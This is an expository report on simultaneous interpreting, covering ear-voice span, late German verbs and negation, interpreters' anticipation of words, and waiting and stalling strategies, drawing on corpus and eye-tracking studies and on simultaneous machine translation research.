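# Speaking before the speaker's meaning is clear: human interpreters, translation machines and AI assistants

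## Why meaning arrives late and why interpreters cannot simply wait

A simultaneous interpreter translates speech while the speaker is still talking. At a conference, the interpreter usually sits in a soundproof booth, hears the speaker through headphones and talks into a microphone that feeds the listeners' earphones. In consecutive interpreting, the older method, speaker and interpreter take turns. The Nuremberg trials of 1945–46 ran in English, French, German and Russian, and the organisers feared that taking turns would slow them badly, so they adopted the simultaneous method. The trials made it widely known. Software now does the same job, producing live captions or a synthetic voice.

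The speaker's language is the source and the listener's language is the target. Human and machine interpreters must often begin a target sentence before hearing the source word that determines the sentence's meaning. AI assistants seem to be in a similar position when they answer or act before a user's intention is clear, but how similar depends on what information is missing.

### How far behind interpreters work

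Every interpreter runs a little behind the speaker. Researchers call the time between hearing something and saying its translation the ear-voice span, or lag. To measure it, they have to match words in one language with their equivalents in the other. Collard and Defrancq (2019) did this in *Predictors of Ear-Voice Span, a corpus-based study with special reference to sex*, using 180 speeches from the European Parliament, with more than 14 hours of interpreting between English, French and Dutch. Transcribers time-tagged roughly every tenth word the interpreter said, along with its equivalent in the source speech. The lag is the time from the start of the source word to the start of the interpreter's word. The main aim was to find out whether lag differs between men and women, and it does not. *A corpus-based study of Ear-Voice Span with special reference to sex*, a summary of the results,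 gives averages of 3.01 seconds for women and 3.05 for men.

*Ear Voice Span in English into Korean Simultaneous Interpretation* (Lee, 2002) also reports an average lag of three seconds, for a very different pair of languages. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2025), a survey of interpreting research for translation engineers, cites averages between two and five seconds.

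A coarser measure gives longer times. In *Modeling Perceived Promptness in Simultaneous Interpreting from Quality, Structure, and Timing Signals*, Zhang and Nakamura (2026) timed 622 segments of Chinese-English interpreting, in both directions, by seven interpreters. They measured from the start of each source segment to the start of its rendering. The mean delay was 4.59 seconds and the median 4.0, but delays varied widely, with 82 renderings starting within about two seconds and 187 taking six or more. Two senior interpreters also rated how well each segment kept pace with the speaker. Delay alone predicted those ratings rather weakly (a correlation of .318), and adding simple features of the wording, such as its length relative to the source, raised the correlation to .632. Interpreters who start fast but then break down or drop content apparently do not come across as prompt.

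Lag also varies within a single speech and between interpreters working on the same speech. The most useful recent evidence on why comes from *Ear–voice span in simultaneous interpreting* (Janikowski and Chmiel, 2025), which uses the Polish Interpreting Corpus, a collection of European Parliament speeches in Polish and English with their interpretations. *Fluency parameters in the Polish Interpreting Corpus (PINC)* (Chmiel, Koržinek and colleagues, 2022) describes the corpus's 39 interpreters as native speakers of Polish who work both into and out of Polish, so researchers can compare the same people in both directions.

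Lag in this corpus depended on the direction of interpreting, whether the speaker read from a script or improvised, how fast the speaker and interpreter talked, the interpreter's experience, and the position of the sentence in the speech and of the word in the sentence. Interpreters also differed in ways these factors did not explain. Contrary to expectations, interpreters' working memory had no detectable effect, and lag was no shorter for numbers and proper names. Handbooks tell students to shorten their lag for these items because context does not help in recalling them.

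In contrast to the Polish study, Collard and Defrancq found no effect of delivery type. Their data included a middle category of half-scripted speeches, which the Polish corpus leaves out, and that may have blurred the contrast. The effect of the speaker's speed is even less settled. In the Parliament recordings from Ghent, lag grew when the speaker talked faster. Lee found the reverse among Korean interpreters working on live television from English spoken at more than 200 words a minute, and suggested that they shortened their lag to avoid losing the next sentence.

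The evidence on word order is more consistent. Frieda Goldman-Eisler reported in 1972 that interpreters lagged further behind when working from German than when working between English and French, and Collard and Defrancq found a longer lag when the source was Dutch. Both languages often put the verb at the end.

### A verb at the end of the sentence

In a German main clause with a compound tense, the auxiliary comes second and the main verb comes last. A constructed example, with a gloss under each word:

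| Die | Ministerin | hat | dem | Vorschlag | der | Kommission | gestern | nicht | zugestimmt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | minister | has | to-the | proposal | of-the | Commission | yesterday | not | agreed |

In English, this means "The minister did not agree to the Commission's proposal yesterday." The words "did not agree" have to come straight after "the minister" in English, but their meaning comes in the last two words of the German sentence.

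After eight words the interpreter knows who acted, on what and when, but not what the minister did. The form "dem" narrows the possibilities a little by showing that the coming verb takes an indirect object, but "zustimmen" (to agree to) and "widersprechen" (to object to) both take one, and they have opposite meanings. Translating "hat" too early can also cause trouble. An interpreter who begins "The minister has..." is stuck when "gestern" arrives, since English does not allow "has agreed yesterday".

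Speakers in the Ghent recordings, who were not speaking German, averaged 156 words a minute. At that rate the sentence would take just under four seconds. An interpreter three seconds behind would start on "The minister" at about the time the speaker reached "nicht", and would hear the verb just in time. An average lag is therefore long enough for a sentence this short, but a ten-word relative clause after "Kommission" would delay the verb by almost another four seconds.

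Machine translation researchers know this problem too. The title of *Don't Until the Final Verb Wait* (Grissom, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2014) imitates German word order. A system in *Learning to Translate in Real-time with Neural Machine Translation* (2016) learned from training to keep reading towards the German verb, but it still had difficulty when the verb was very far from its subject.

Interpreters often start speaking before they know exactly what the speaker means, and accept the risk of getting it wrong. The speaker does not stop while they catch up, and they have to remember everything they have heard but not yet said. In principle, it would be best to wait until the meaning is clear. Collard and Defrancq cite an estimate from 1971 that the ideal moment to start is as soon as nothing in the unit is ambiguous.

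To measure what happens when interpreters fall behind, Lee compared 30 recordings of English speeches with their Korean interpretations by eight professionals. He scored each interpreted sentence for accuracy by how well its words corresponded to the original.

| | Lag under 2 seconds | Lag over 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the sentence itself | 82.6% | 66.8% |
| Accuracy of the sentence after it | 60.0% | 38.6% |

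The damage to the following sentence is the more informative result, because it suggests that taking extra time on one sentence leaves less time for the next. The comparison does not prove that waiting caused the errors. The English sentences in the long-lag group were also longer (24.1 syllables against 16.5), and a hard sentence could cause both a long lag and a poor rendering. But the interpreters also left out 148 of the 555 English sentences, which the accuracy scores exclude. If some of these omissions happened because the interpreters fell behind, the table understates the harm.

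Waiting also causes social problems. Sperber and colleagues note that the lag needs to be especially short at the end of a speech, since people may need to applaud or reply, and listeners still waiting for the translation are left in an awkward position.

### Three things that can be unresolved

At "gestern" in the example, the interpreter has heard neither the verb nor the polarity, which is whether the statement amounts to a yes or a no. An interpreter who has followed the debate may be fairly sure that the verb will be "agree" but have no idea whether a "nicht" is coming. If it does come, an interpreter who has already said "agreed" will have conveyed the opposite of the speaker's meaning, even with the right verb. The polarity also depends on the verb, since "nicht widersprochen" ("did not object") is close to a yes.

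Even after hearing all ten words, a listener may not know the speaker's purpose. An opposition member may mean the sentence as an accusation, a coalition partner as a threat to leave the government, and a Commission official as a request to reopen talks. A certain tone of voice would make it ironic.

Interpreters care a great deal about the speaker's purpose. In the tradition that Sperber and colleagues describe, what the speaker meant counts for more than what the speaker said, and a good rendering carries over a hidden accusation. Interpreters can infer the purpose partly from the speaker's gestures and slides and from the kind of event, and in a parliament they normally know the speaker's party and the item under debate. So an interpreter in the booth usually has a fair idea of the purpose but does not yet have the full wording. There are exceptions, such as deadpan irony, and in those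 cases the interpreter can seldom ask what the speaker meant, because asking is mostly possible only in consecutive work.

An interpreter waiting for a verb will hear it within seconds, whatever the interpreter does. A person who types a request to an AI assistant has often supplied all the words at once, so if their purpose is still unclear, waiting will not necessarily clarify it, and it may never become clear unless somebody asks.

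### Describing people and machines in the same terms

Several terms from research on simultaneous machine translation also apply to human interpreters. A prefix is the part of a sentence received or produced so far. At each step, a system takes one of two actions. READ takes in another piece of the source, typically a word or a short stretch of sound, and WRITE outputs another piece of the translation. The policy is the rule that chooses between them. The simplest well-known policy, wait-k, reads k words and then alternates between writing and reading. *STACL* (2018) took this idea from interpreters' habit of starting a few seconds after the speaker.

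*Average Token Delay* (2022) sets this out formally. An ordinary translation system chooses each target word y<sub>t</sub> with the whole source sentence x in view. A simultaneous system has only a prefix of x. If g(t) stands for the number of source words read by the time the system writes target word t, the probability of a translation of n words is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P\big(y_t \mid x_{\le g(t)},\, y_{<t}\big)$$

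Each target word depends on the source words heard so far and on the target words already written. The function g never decreases, because the number of source words heard cannot go down.

A system that never guesses can start the example by READing "Die" and WRITing "The", then READing "Ministerin" and WRITing "minister". It must then READ seven more words, up to "nicht", before "did not" is reasonably safe. After one more READ, "zugestimmt", it can WRITE the rest of the English. In the notation, g(1) = 1, g(2) = 2, g(3) = g(4) = 9, and g is 10 from "agree" onwards. The jump from 2 to 9 occurs because the verb phrase comes late in the German.

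Human interpreters can do more than wait for more speech (READ) or translate (WRITE), and some recent systems copy them. *Redefining Machine Simultaneous Interpretation* (2026) keeps these two actions and adds others for dropping material, splitting a sentence, summarising part of it and using a pronoun.

In this report, a commitment is output that listeners have received and that nobody can now change unnoticed. Every word a human interpreter speaks is immediately a commitment. *The interpreter as developer* (2026), an interpreter's account of building an on-screen aid for the booth, points out that a term or number that appears after the interpreter has committed to a rendering cannot shape it, even if it is accurate.

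Interpreters and machines have four ways of coping when the words so far do not settle the meaning. They can predict what is coming and perhaps anticipate it, for instance by saying "did not agree" before the speaker has said "nicht zugestimmt". They can wait after "The minister" until the verb arrives. They can choose wording that leaves the point open, such as "As for the Commission's proposal, the minister yesterday...", which stays true whether she agreed or refused. Or they can commit to a meaning early and correct it afterwards, as in "The minister agreed, or rather, did not agree."

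## How human interpreters predict the end of a sentence

Interpreters anticipate when they translate part of a sentence before the speaker has said it. A recording can show this, because the interpreter's word comes before the speaker's. But interpreters can also predict how a sentence will end without anticipating it. An interpreter may be almost sure of the verb and still wait to hear it, and then the recording shows nothing unusual.

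An interpreter takes a risk either by acting on a guess or by waiting. *Rethinking anticipation*, Guarini's experiment on German sentences with a late "not", explains this trade-off using Daniel Gile's effort model, in which listening, speaking and remembering all draw on one limited supply of attention. An interpreter who says a German verb early has less to remember, which leaves more attention for listening and speaking. Anticipating may also need some spare attention, since two of Guarini's interpreters thought they had done it more, or better, when the speech was slow.

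### What the guesses are based on

Researchers usually divide the cues into linguistic and extralinguistic. The simplest linguistic cue is a fixed phrase. Van Besien's *Anticipation in Simultaneous Interpretation* (1999) takes an example from the German scholar Wolfram Wilss, in which a member of parliament begins "Namens meiner Fraktion darf ich" ("on behalf of my group may I"). This is a standard way to open a speech of thanks, so the interpreter said "I should like to thank" long before the speaker got to "danken". Some late verbs also add so little meaning that interpreters can safely guess them. In another of Wilss's examples, the sentence ends in "befinden", which there means little more than "to be".

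A noun that often goes with a particular verb is a weaker cue. In German, "eine Entscheidung" (a decision) makes "treffen" (to take) likely, but other verbs are possible. Extralinguistic cues include the subject of the meeting, the speaker's position and what people have said so far, such as the debate that leads an interpreter to expect "zugestimmt" (agreed).

The division is hard to apply to real interpreting. Van Besien found that knowledge of the situation played a part in almost every case he examined, and that the surrounding words gave a recognisable cue in only three. In one of these, the words "der Frage" ("the question") pointed to "übergehen" ("move on to"), and the interpreter said "discuter" ("discuss"), which is close in meaning but not the same.

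The Soviet scholar Ghelly Chernov grouped all of this under the term redundancy. A message is redundant to the extent that some parts repeat or imply others, so that a listener could reconstruct a missing piece from the rest. Speakers return to topics and announce what they are about to say, and only a few verbs fit a sentence that mentions a committee and a proposal. According to Pöchhacker and Stögerer's *50 Years of Research on Anticipation in SI*, redundancy was central to the model of interpreting that Chernov published in 1978. He later proposed that simultaneous interpreting is possible only because interpreters can anticipate how a message will develop.

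The strong claim is difficult to test directly because every natural speech contains some redundancy. A weaker version is testable, namely that interpreters should be faster, or show signs of expecting a word, when the context narrows down what can follow. The idea also suggests that context will give interpreters little help with names, figures and, quite often, a German "nicht" ("not").

### Seventy-eight anticipations at a railway meeting

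Van Besien used transcripts of a meeting about buying railway equipment, published by the interpreter and researcher Marianne Lederer. Two professional interpreters took turns during the meeting, and each then interpreted the other's parts from tape. This gave two complete French versions of about 55 minutes of German discussion. Lederer had divided the transcripts into three-second slices, which show roughly how much the speaker had said when the interpreter spoke.

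Lederer had noticed only a few anticipations in this material, but Van Besien counted 78, or one every 85 seconds. One interpreter produced 31 and the other 47, a difference that could be due to chance. Sixty were verbs, six were noun phrases, and six were adverb phrases, pronouns or a conjunction. The other six were open-ended ways of starting a sentence that let the interpreter postpone the verb instead of guessing it.

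Lederer's impression and Van Besien's count may differ partly because they counted different things as anticipation. In eight of Van Besien's cases, all verbs, the interpreter and the speaker produced the word at about the same time. Lederer explained such cases by saying that the interpreter has already decided what the speaker means and listens only to check. The tape sessions may also have raised the count, since both interpreters had worked at the meeting and might have remembered how some sentences ended. Van Besien does not separate the live passages from the taped ones.

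He classed 49 anticipations as correct translations of what the speaker went on to say and 29 as approximations. There is no category for wrong guesses, so "approximation" covers a good deal. Here is one of them in English, with the key words in the original:

| Three-second slice | Speaker | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | has at the meeting of the joint TEE | drawn up by the Guignard group for the ten |
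| 4 | committee on 29 November | prototypes was studied (*étudié*) on the twenty- |
| 5 | finally been approved (*genehmigt*) and released | ninth of November in the TEE |
| 6 | for use | group, it was adopted (*adopté*) |

When the interpreter said "étudié" ("studied"), the speaker had mentioned a test programme, a committee and a date, but no verb. A committee can amend, reject or approve a programme, and will normally have studied it in each case. So "studied" was a safe guess, but much weaker than what the speaker meant. For a few seconds the French-speaking participant had reason to think the programme was still under discussion. On hearing "genehmigt" ("approved"), the interpreter added that the committee had adopted it.

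In the other example, the speaker explains that the estimated costs in a note were too low and asks the others to increase ("erhöhen") the figure from 1.2 to 1.4 million Swiss francs. The German verb comes almost at the end. Before hearing it, the interpreter asked them to "modifier" (modify) the note and then to "inscrire" (enter) 1.4 million instead of 1.2 million. Van Besien counts both verbs as approximations. The interpreter never went back to say "increase" and didn't need to, because the increase was clear from the two figures. The speaker had also said that the old figure was too low, so the interpreter may well have predicted "increase" and chosen a more cautious verb anyway.

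Interpreters sometimes committed to a meaning before the speaker had made it clear. When a German speaker listed four railway companies that "haben sich im Prinzip einverstanden erklärt" ("have agreed in principle"), the interpreter said "ont accepté" ("have accepted") at least three seconds before the speaker reached "einverstanden". The prediction was correct, but if the companies had refused, the French listener would have heard the opposite of what the speaker said.

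The interpreters repaired only four of the 29 approximations. Van Besien concludes that interpreters rely more on their expectations than on the incoming words when they anticipate. But if most approximations were like "modifier", they did not need repairing, so the low number of repairs is weak evidence of how closely the interpreters were listening.

### Choosing sentences that invite anticipation

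A rate of one every 85 seconds shows little about what interpreters do when they have a good opportunity. Jörg (1997) studied this in *Bridging the gap*, using a speech by Roman Herzog, then president of Germany. Six professionals and six advanced students interpreted 17.5 minutes of German into English. Half were native German speakers and half were native English speakers. Jörg then scored their versions of 26 sentences that seemed likely to call for anticipation.

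Monika Stögerer repeated the experiment in 2019 with a 19-minute German speech and eight advanced students, half native speakers of German and half of French, who interpreted into French. Pöchhacker and Stögerer give both sets of results, as percentages of the selected sentences:

| | Jörg: English natives | Jörg: German natives | Stögerer: French natives | Stögerer: German natives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
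| Anticipated | 53 | 51 | 40.4 | 52.9 |
| Exact | 24 | 35 | 20.2 | 26.0 |
| More general | 25 | 15 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| Incorrect | 4 | 1 | 8.7 | 14.4 |

Interpreters anticipated the verb in about half of these sentences, and native speakers of German predicted it exactly more often. That makes sense if prediction depends on knowing the source language well, since someone who grew up with German has a better feel for which verb is coming, even when translating into a foreign language.

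The last row is harder to explain, because more than a quarter of the German natives' anticipations in Stögerer's experiment were incorrect, against one in fifty in Jörg's. Some of these errors seem to be mistakes in French rather than in prediction. In one example that Pöchhacker and Stögerer list as incorrect, the speaker says that "we" should make every possible effort to spread alternative energy sources, with the verb "unternehmen" at the end. The student had understood where the sentence was going but said "prendre tous les efforts", which is not idiomatic French. The groups were also tiny. With four people and 26 sentences each, the difference between 8.7 and 14.4 per cent is six sentences.

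### Context against word pairs

Counting anticipations does not show which cues produced them, so researchers have varied the cues and measured how soon after the speaker's verb the interpreter's verb begins. Hodzik and Williams (2017) compared two cues in *Predictive processes during simultaneous interpreting from German into English*. One was context, meaning how far the rest of the sentence narrows down the verb. The other was transitional probability, meaning how likely one word is to appear with another.

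Twenty English-speaking students of German repeated German verb-final sentences aloud as they heard them, a task called shadowing. In a second experiment, 22 such students and 11 trainee and practising interpreters interpreted the same sentences into English. A helpful context sped people up in both tasks. Transitional probability, the likelihood that one word follows another, appeared to help only in shadowing. Participants rarely anticipated the verb. When interpreting, they said it before the speaker did in 2.4 per cent of sequences.

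A larger experiment, by Hodzik, Özdemir and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic syntactic restructuring during simultaneous interpreting from Turkish into English*, tested 33 professional interpreters and 32 trainees. Turkish normally puts the verb last in every kind of clause. The transitional probability of a noun–verb pair is the share of the noun's occurrences in a large collection of texts in which that verb accompanies it:

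$$TP = \frac{\text{occurrences of the noun with the verb}}{\text{all occurrences of the noun}}$$

The strong pairs, such as "protect nature", averaged 0.83, and the weak ones, such as "protect democracy", averaged 0.04. Each pair appeared in two contexts. In the helpful one, a new administration, "because it is concerned about the country's future", protects democracy. In the neutral one, the middle of the sentence meant only "as can be understood from the general situation", so almost any ending could follow.

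The helpful context again shortened the delay on the verb, by about 11 per cent if the published figures are logarithms of milliseconds, as their size suggests. It also raised the odds of interpreters putting the verb straight after the subject in English about fourfold. Strong word pairs had no overall effect on either measure. Both cues had helped 66 other Turkish speakers guess the missing verbs when they weren't interpreting, so the interpreters seem to have made little use of the information in the word pairs.

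Hodzik and colleagues suspect that reordering interferes with the effect of transitional probability. The Turkish noun comes before its verb but has to follow it in English, which may break up the pair. In support, they cite a follow-up experiment in which the German sentences had the same word order as English and transitional probability did make a difference, but its participants had no interpreting experience.

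These delays are indirect evidence of prediction. None of the interpreters in the Turkish experiment said the verb before hearing it. A helpful context might make a verb easier to understand once it arrives, which would make the interpreter quicker without any prediction.

### Predictions that nobody speaks

Eye movements avoid this problem because they can show what a listener expects before the word arrives. In a well-known 1999 experiment, people looked at a picture of a boy in a room with a cake and some toys. When they heard "The boy will eat the", they turned their eyes to the cake before the speaker said "cake". They did not do this when the verb was "move". Researchers call this method the visual world paradigm.

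*Prediction during simultaneous interpreting* (Amos, Seeber and Pickering, 2022) studied prediction in 24 professional conference interpreters and 24 professional translators with no training in simultaneous interpreting, all native speakers of French. They interpreted 32 slow, highly predictable English sentences into French. In one, a dentist asks a man "to open his mouth a little wider". In earlier tests, French speakers had supplied the expected word in over 90 per cent of their answers in each language.

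About a second before the key word, four pictures appeared. Three were unrelated to the sentence. The fourth could be a mouth, a mouse (which sounds like "mouth"), a cork (because the French "bouchon" sounds like "bouche", or mouth) or, for comparison, a bone. If people already had the sound of the English or French word in mind, they should have looked at the mouse or the cork more than at the bone.

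The interpreters began to look more at the mouth than at the bone 600 milliseconds before the speaker said "mouth", and the translators about 400 milliseconds before. An eye movement takes 150 to 200 milliseconds to prepare, so the expectation must have formed even earlier. The difference between the groups was not statistically reliable, though a modest advantage could easily go undetected in groups of this size. Neither group looked at the mouse or the cork more than at the bone, so they seem to have predicted the meaning without preparing the word itself.

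There is one possible exception, from an exploratory analysis. When participants had started interpreting at least 2.5 seconds before the key word, they turned to the mouth about half a second sooner than on the other trials. They also briefly looked at the mouse more than at the bone. Amos and colleagues do not know whether predicting well lets people start sooner or staying close behind the speaker makes it easier to predict.

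A glance at a picture cannot show what form the prediction takes or whether the person would have been willing to say the word aloud. The pictures may also make prediction easier by narrowing the possibilities to four, although interpreters at conferences often have slides to look at. The method works best for things that are easy to draw, such as a mouth, and less well for "agreed" or "did not agree".

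### Two routes to a prediction

Psychologists have proposed two ways people form such expectations. In prediction by association, a word automatically brings related words to mind, as "eat" might bring up "turkey". In prediction by production, listeners use the mental processes they use to speak to work out what they would say next in the speaker's place. This takes more effort but can use everything the listener knows about the situation.

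*A dual route of prediction-by-production and prediction-by-association during simultaneous interpreting* (Xie, Zheng and Muñoz Martín, 2026) tests cases where the two routes lead to different objects. It also moves from single sentences to whole paragraphs, which demand more of memory but supply more context. Twenty-two professionals and 35 students, all native speakers of Chinese, interpreted a travel story from English. In one passage, commuters in a station shop early in the morning are either "eating" or "buying" freshly made bread, and the screen showed bread, juice, a turkey and a bone.

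Turkey was more strongly associated with "eat" than bread was, but commuters are unlikely to eat a whole turkey at a station. After "eating", both the professionals and the students looked more at the bread than at the turkey before they heard "bread", so the situation influenced their predictions more than the association did. After "buying", the professionals looked about equally at the bread and the juice, while the students looked more at the juice. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign of association, since juice had the stronger link to "buy".

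The evidence for the first route is better than the evidence for the second. Juice is a sensible thing to buy at a station, so looking at it does not require an automatic association. But when people read the story and chose the likeliest object, they picked the intended one 63 per cent of the time for "buying" verbs, whereas the students preferred juice. Xie and colleagues also measured associations directly by asking people which nouns came to mind for each verb, and stronger associations did not lead to more looks at any of the objects. Higher transitional probability did lead to more looks at the bread in both groups, and at the turkey among the students.

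That last result seems to contradict the Turkish and German experiments, in which word pairs made no overall difference to interpreting. Word order may explain this, because English and Chinese both normally put the verb before its object, so interpreters could keep the pair in its original order. The experiments also used different measures, and a word pair might attract an interpreter's eyes without making the interpreter speak sooner.

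Xie and colleagues accept that eye movements cannot prove that listeners were silently rehearsing the speaker's words. Their results show that listeners used the wider situation. This fits prediction by production, but listeners could also do so without involving the speech system.

### A general skill or an answer to German word order?

Some researchers treat anticipation as a basic part of interpreting, and others as a response to particular language pairs. Van Besien's data give some support to both views. Both interpreters anticipated often, which he takes as evidence of a general strategy, but 60 of the 78 cases were verbs, which come late in German but are needed early in French. He said a comparison with a language pair that has similar word order was needed, but he had no such recordings.

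Much of this dispute can be resolved by distinguishing prediction, which is expecting a word, from anticipation, which is saying it before the speaker does. In the eye-tracking experiments, participants predicted words while interpreting from English into French and into Chinese, even though they had no late verb to wait for. People appear to predict whenever they understand speech, whatever the language pair. Anticipation is useful mainly when a word has to come earlier in the translation than it does in the original speech.

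Word order alone cannot explain anticipation. The Turkish sentences all ended in a verb, but no interpreter anticipated one. The sentences were isolated and eight words long, so the interpreters had little to base a guess on and did not have to wait long for the verb. The railway interpreters knew the subject and the people, and some of the sentences they interpreted lasted ten seconds or more. Interpreters probably anticipate a word only when it comes late, they have good reason to expect it, and waiting for it would cause real difficulty.

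The evidence on whether training improves prediction is mixed. Pöchhacker and Stögerer report that Jörg found few differences between professionals and students, while Xie and colleagues cite him as finding that professionals did better. Hodzik, Özdemir and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these accounts, saying that professionals anticipated about as often as students but more of their anticipations were exact. In their own experiment, context helped both groups about equally. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Agnieszka Chmiel that found no difference in how quickly professionals and trainees translated predictable words.

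Xie and colleagues found the clearest advantage for professionals, who looked at the right object sooner than students did and stopped looking at unsuitable ones sooner. The professionals also kept checking the other pictures after settling on one, while the students tended to keep looking at the one they had chosen. The professionals were older as well as more experienced, so training may not be the only cause. The translators in Geneva show that people can predict while interpreting without having trained for it.

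Teachers have nevertheless designed exercises in anticipation. If these exercises help, they may do so more by teaching students when a prediction is good enough to say aloud than by teaching them to predict. None of these experiments tested that directly, because they measured what people expected or how soon they spoke and did not vary the consequences of a wrong guess.

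## Waiting, stalling and wording that leaves the point open

The simplest option for interpreters who do not trust a guess is to stop talking until they hear the word they need. In July 2020 Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, told the European Parliament that strict quarantine rules had kept many citizens from saying goodbye to dying relatives. Her sentence began "Viele Bürgerinnen und Bürger konnten" ("many citizens could"), and the "not" and the main verb came near the end. In a recording that Guarini analysed, the English interpreter said "Many citizens", fell silent for five seconds and then went on with "were not able to".

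Guarini doubts that an audience would find such a pause unnatural. The interpreter pays for it in other ways.

### What a silence costs

Gile's Effort Model, as Guarini sets it out, divides an interpreter's work into four efforts. Listening and analysis (L) runs from recognising sounds to following the logic of the sentence. Production (P) includes planning the translation, saying it and checking it for mistakes. Memory (M) holds whatever the interpreter has heard but not yet said, and coordination (C) is the work of dividing attention among the other three. If A is the capacity they share, an interpreter can keep going only as long as

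$$L + P + M + C \le A$$

If the demands exceed A, the interpreter starts to leave things out, make mistakes or produce clumsy sentences.

Waiting lowers P, since the interpreter is saying nothing, but M rises with every word the speaker adds. At 140 words a minute, a five-second wait adds about twelve words. When the verb comes, the interpreter has to say all of this from memory while listening to the start of the next sentence. L, P and M are then all high, so the hardest moment comes just after the wait ends.

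Kilian Seeber's Cognitive Load Model describes the same problem in more detail. Gile's listening effort mainly covers the speaker's words, while Seeber also counts the work interpreters do to hear and process their own. He adds separate terms for storage, which grows while the interpreter waits for a late verb, and for interference, the extra load when overlapping tasks disrupt each other. Guarini reports that Seeber and Kerzel found evidence in 2011 that German sentences with the verb at the end put more load on interpreters working into English than sentences with an early verb. They also describe a "spillover effect", in which waiting briefly reduces the load but increases it later.

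One of Guarini's own recordings looks like a case of this. In a speech, the German president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, said that in South Africa, too, the discussion about the past is not over. The interpreter was still in the middle of the previous sentence. After saying "Each people must learn from its past and", the interpreter fell silent for about four seconds, while Steinmeier spoke the whole new sentence. The interpreter then added "take this forward", paused for two more seconds and said "South Africa's history is ongoing", which left out the discussion and lost most of the meaning. In Lee's Korean recordings, too, the sentence after a long lag was much less accurate than the sentence after a short one.

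The Effort Model explains such failures better than it predicts them. It gives no way to measure A in advance, so after any omission one can say that the interpreter ran out of capacity. Some omissions have nothing to do with overload. The translation scholar Anthony Pym distinguishes high-risk omissions, which damage the message, from low-risk ones, in which the interpreter drops something dispensable to save time.

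Interpreters can also gain time without falling silent. Seeber, in *Temporale Aspekte der Antizipation beim Simultandolmetschen von SOV-Strukturen aus dem Deutschen* (2005), compared waiting with three alternatives. An interpreter who stalls fills the pause with words that add nothing new. Seeber suspected that this strains memory even more than waiting, because the interpreter has to store the incoming words while making up sensible sentences. Splitting the sentence into several short ones lightens the load at first but can postpone it, because the interpreter has to connect the pieces later. Anticipation seemed to him to take the least time and effort but to be the most likely to produce an error. His arguments were theoretical, and he did not measure the four loads against each other.

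On this account, the drawbacks of stalling seem to outweigh its benefits. Its advantage is that listeners hear a continuous voice and have no reason to wonder whether the interpreter has lost track of the speech.

### A "not" at the end of the sentence

Guarini's main experiment used German sentences in which "nicht" ("not") comes late. After "Diese Hoffnung hat sich" ("this hope has"), for example, the next word may be "erfüllt" ("come true") or "nicht". An interpreter who is unsure of a verb can use a vaguer one, as Van Besien's interpreters did, but no vaguer wording covers both "has" and "has not". A wrong guess does the most damage here because it reverses the message, and the interpreter can fix it only by correcting it openly.

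Nine professionals took part, with between five and 43 years of experience. They worked into English over Zoom, from sound alone. German speakers had re-recorded two political speeches, and Guarini set each to a fixed speed. Steinmeier's, given at the Apartheid Museum in South Africa, ran at 100 words a minute and contained 13 of the sentences she wanted. The other, on the European Union, was by Olaf Scholz, then finance minister. It ran at 140 words a minute and contained 11. Technical problems left her with 114 renderings from the slow speech and 88 from the fast one. For each, she worked out how the interpreter had got past the "nicht":

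| | Slow speech (114 renderings) | Fast speech (88 renderings) |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipating | 2 | 3 |
| Waiting in silence | 38 | 6 |
| Still finishing the previous sentence | 34 | 46 |
| Following close behind the speaker | 19 | 20 |
| Changing the order | 15 | 2 |
| Keeping a long lag throughout | 6 | 0 |
| Stalling | 0 | 2 |
| Turning the negative into a positive | 1 | 0 |
| Omitting the sentence | 2 | 11 |

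Five renderings count twice because the interpreter did two of these things.

The interpreters anticipated in only five of 202 renderings, whereas Jörg's had anticipated about half of the late verbs in his selected sentences. Seeber's 2005 paper includes a pilot with an even greater contrast. One professional interpreted ten pairs of matching German sentences into French, with one sentence in each pair spoken at 120 words a minute and the other at 144. The interpreter anticipated the verb in seven pairs, at one speed or both, and on average said it 3.4 seconds early in the slower speech and 2.4 seconds early in the faster one. In one of these sentences, the speaker says that "we must" ensure both the efficiency and the transparency of the enlarged European Union. By the time the interpreter needed the verb "sicherstellen" ("ensure"), it was clear that the statement was positive, and several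 English or French verbs would have worked.

The fear of reversing the meaning probably explains part of this difference. One of Guarini's interpreters remembered jumping in early and thinking "ooh dangerous". But Guarini did not test similar sentences without "nicht", so she cannot separate the effect of the negation from other causes. Some of her sentences lasted only about two seconds, so interpreters had little to gain by guessing. In 80 renderings, the interpreter was still busy with the previous sentence and heard the "nicht" before needing it.

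Interpreters finish the previous sentence because of something they did earlier, such as waiting, and Guarini recognises that this is not really a choice. Doing so solves the problem of the late "nicht" but leaves the interpreter further behind. It accounts for more than half of the renderings in the fast speech, where deliberate waiting almost disappeared. When interpreters did wait, the silence averaged 2.25 seconds in both speeches, but some silences in the slow one lasted six or eight seconds.

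The rise in omissions fits the idea that interpreters who fall behind have to drop something, but the evidence is weaker than the totals suggest. One interpreter, who complained of several distractions, made five of the eleven omissions in the fast speech and both of those in the slow one. Another omission was apparently deliberate, since the interpreter heard a whole sentence that repeated an earlier point and calmly left it out. The fast and slow conditions also used different speeches, so Scholz's sentences may simply have been harder to interpret than Steinmeier's.

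Waiting protects an interpreter against a wrong prediction, but not against mishearing or forgetting. Guarini did not rate the quality of the renderings, which matters because two of her examples reverse what Scholz said, although the interpreters had heard the full sentence before speaking. One interpreter rendered "Es geht also nicht um Transferzahlungen" ("So this is not about transfer payments") as "It's also a question of transfer payments", perhaps carrying over the German "also", which means "so". Guarini lists this among cases in which interpreters turned a negative sentence into a positive one, but here the change reversed the meaning. Another interpreter rendered "Damit stellen wir den Steuerwettbewerb nicht ein" ("This does not mean that we are ending tax competition") as "We will not enter into tax competition", keeping the "not" but changing the verb from ending to entering.

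### How interpreters judge the risk

Guarini also talked to the interpreters about how they usually work, and three described very different habits. One rarely anticipates, because of the danger of a mistake, and instead chooses the least committal word possible and makes it more exact as the speaker goes on. Another anticipates and corrects any guess that turns out to be wrong. A third works for the European Patent Office, where listeners complain that they are "not getting any translation" if the interpreter pauses for even a few seconds. This interpreter has got into the habit of anticipating in other settings too.

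The interpreters had all worked on the same two speeches, so the difference between them comes from what each considers the greater danger. The Patent Office interpreter regards silence as a failure that the audience notices at once, whereas an interpreter with more patient listeners can treat it as the safe option.

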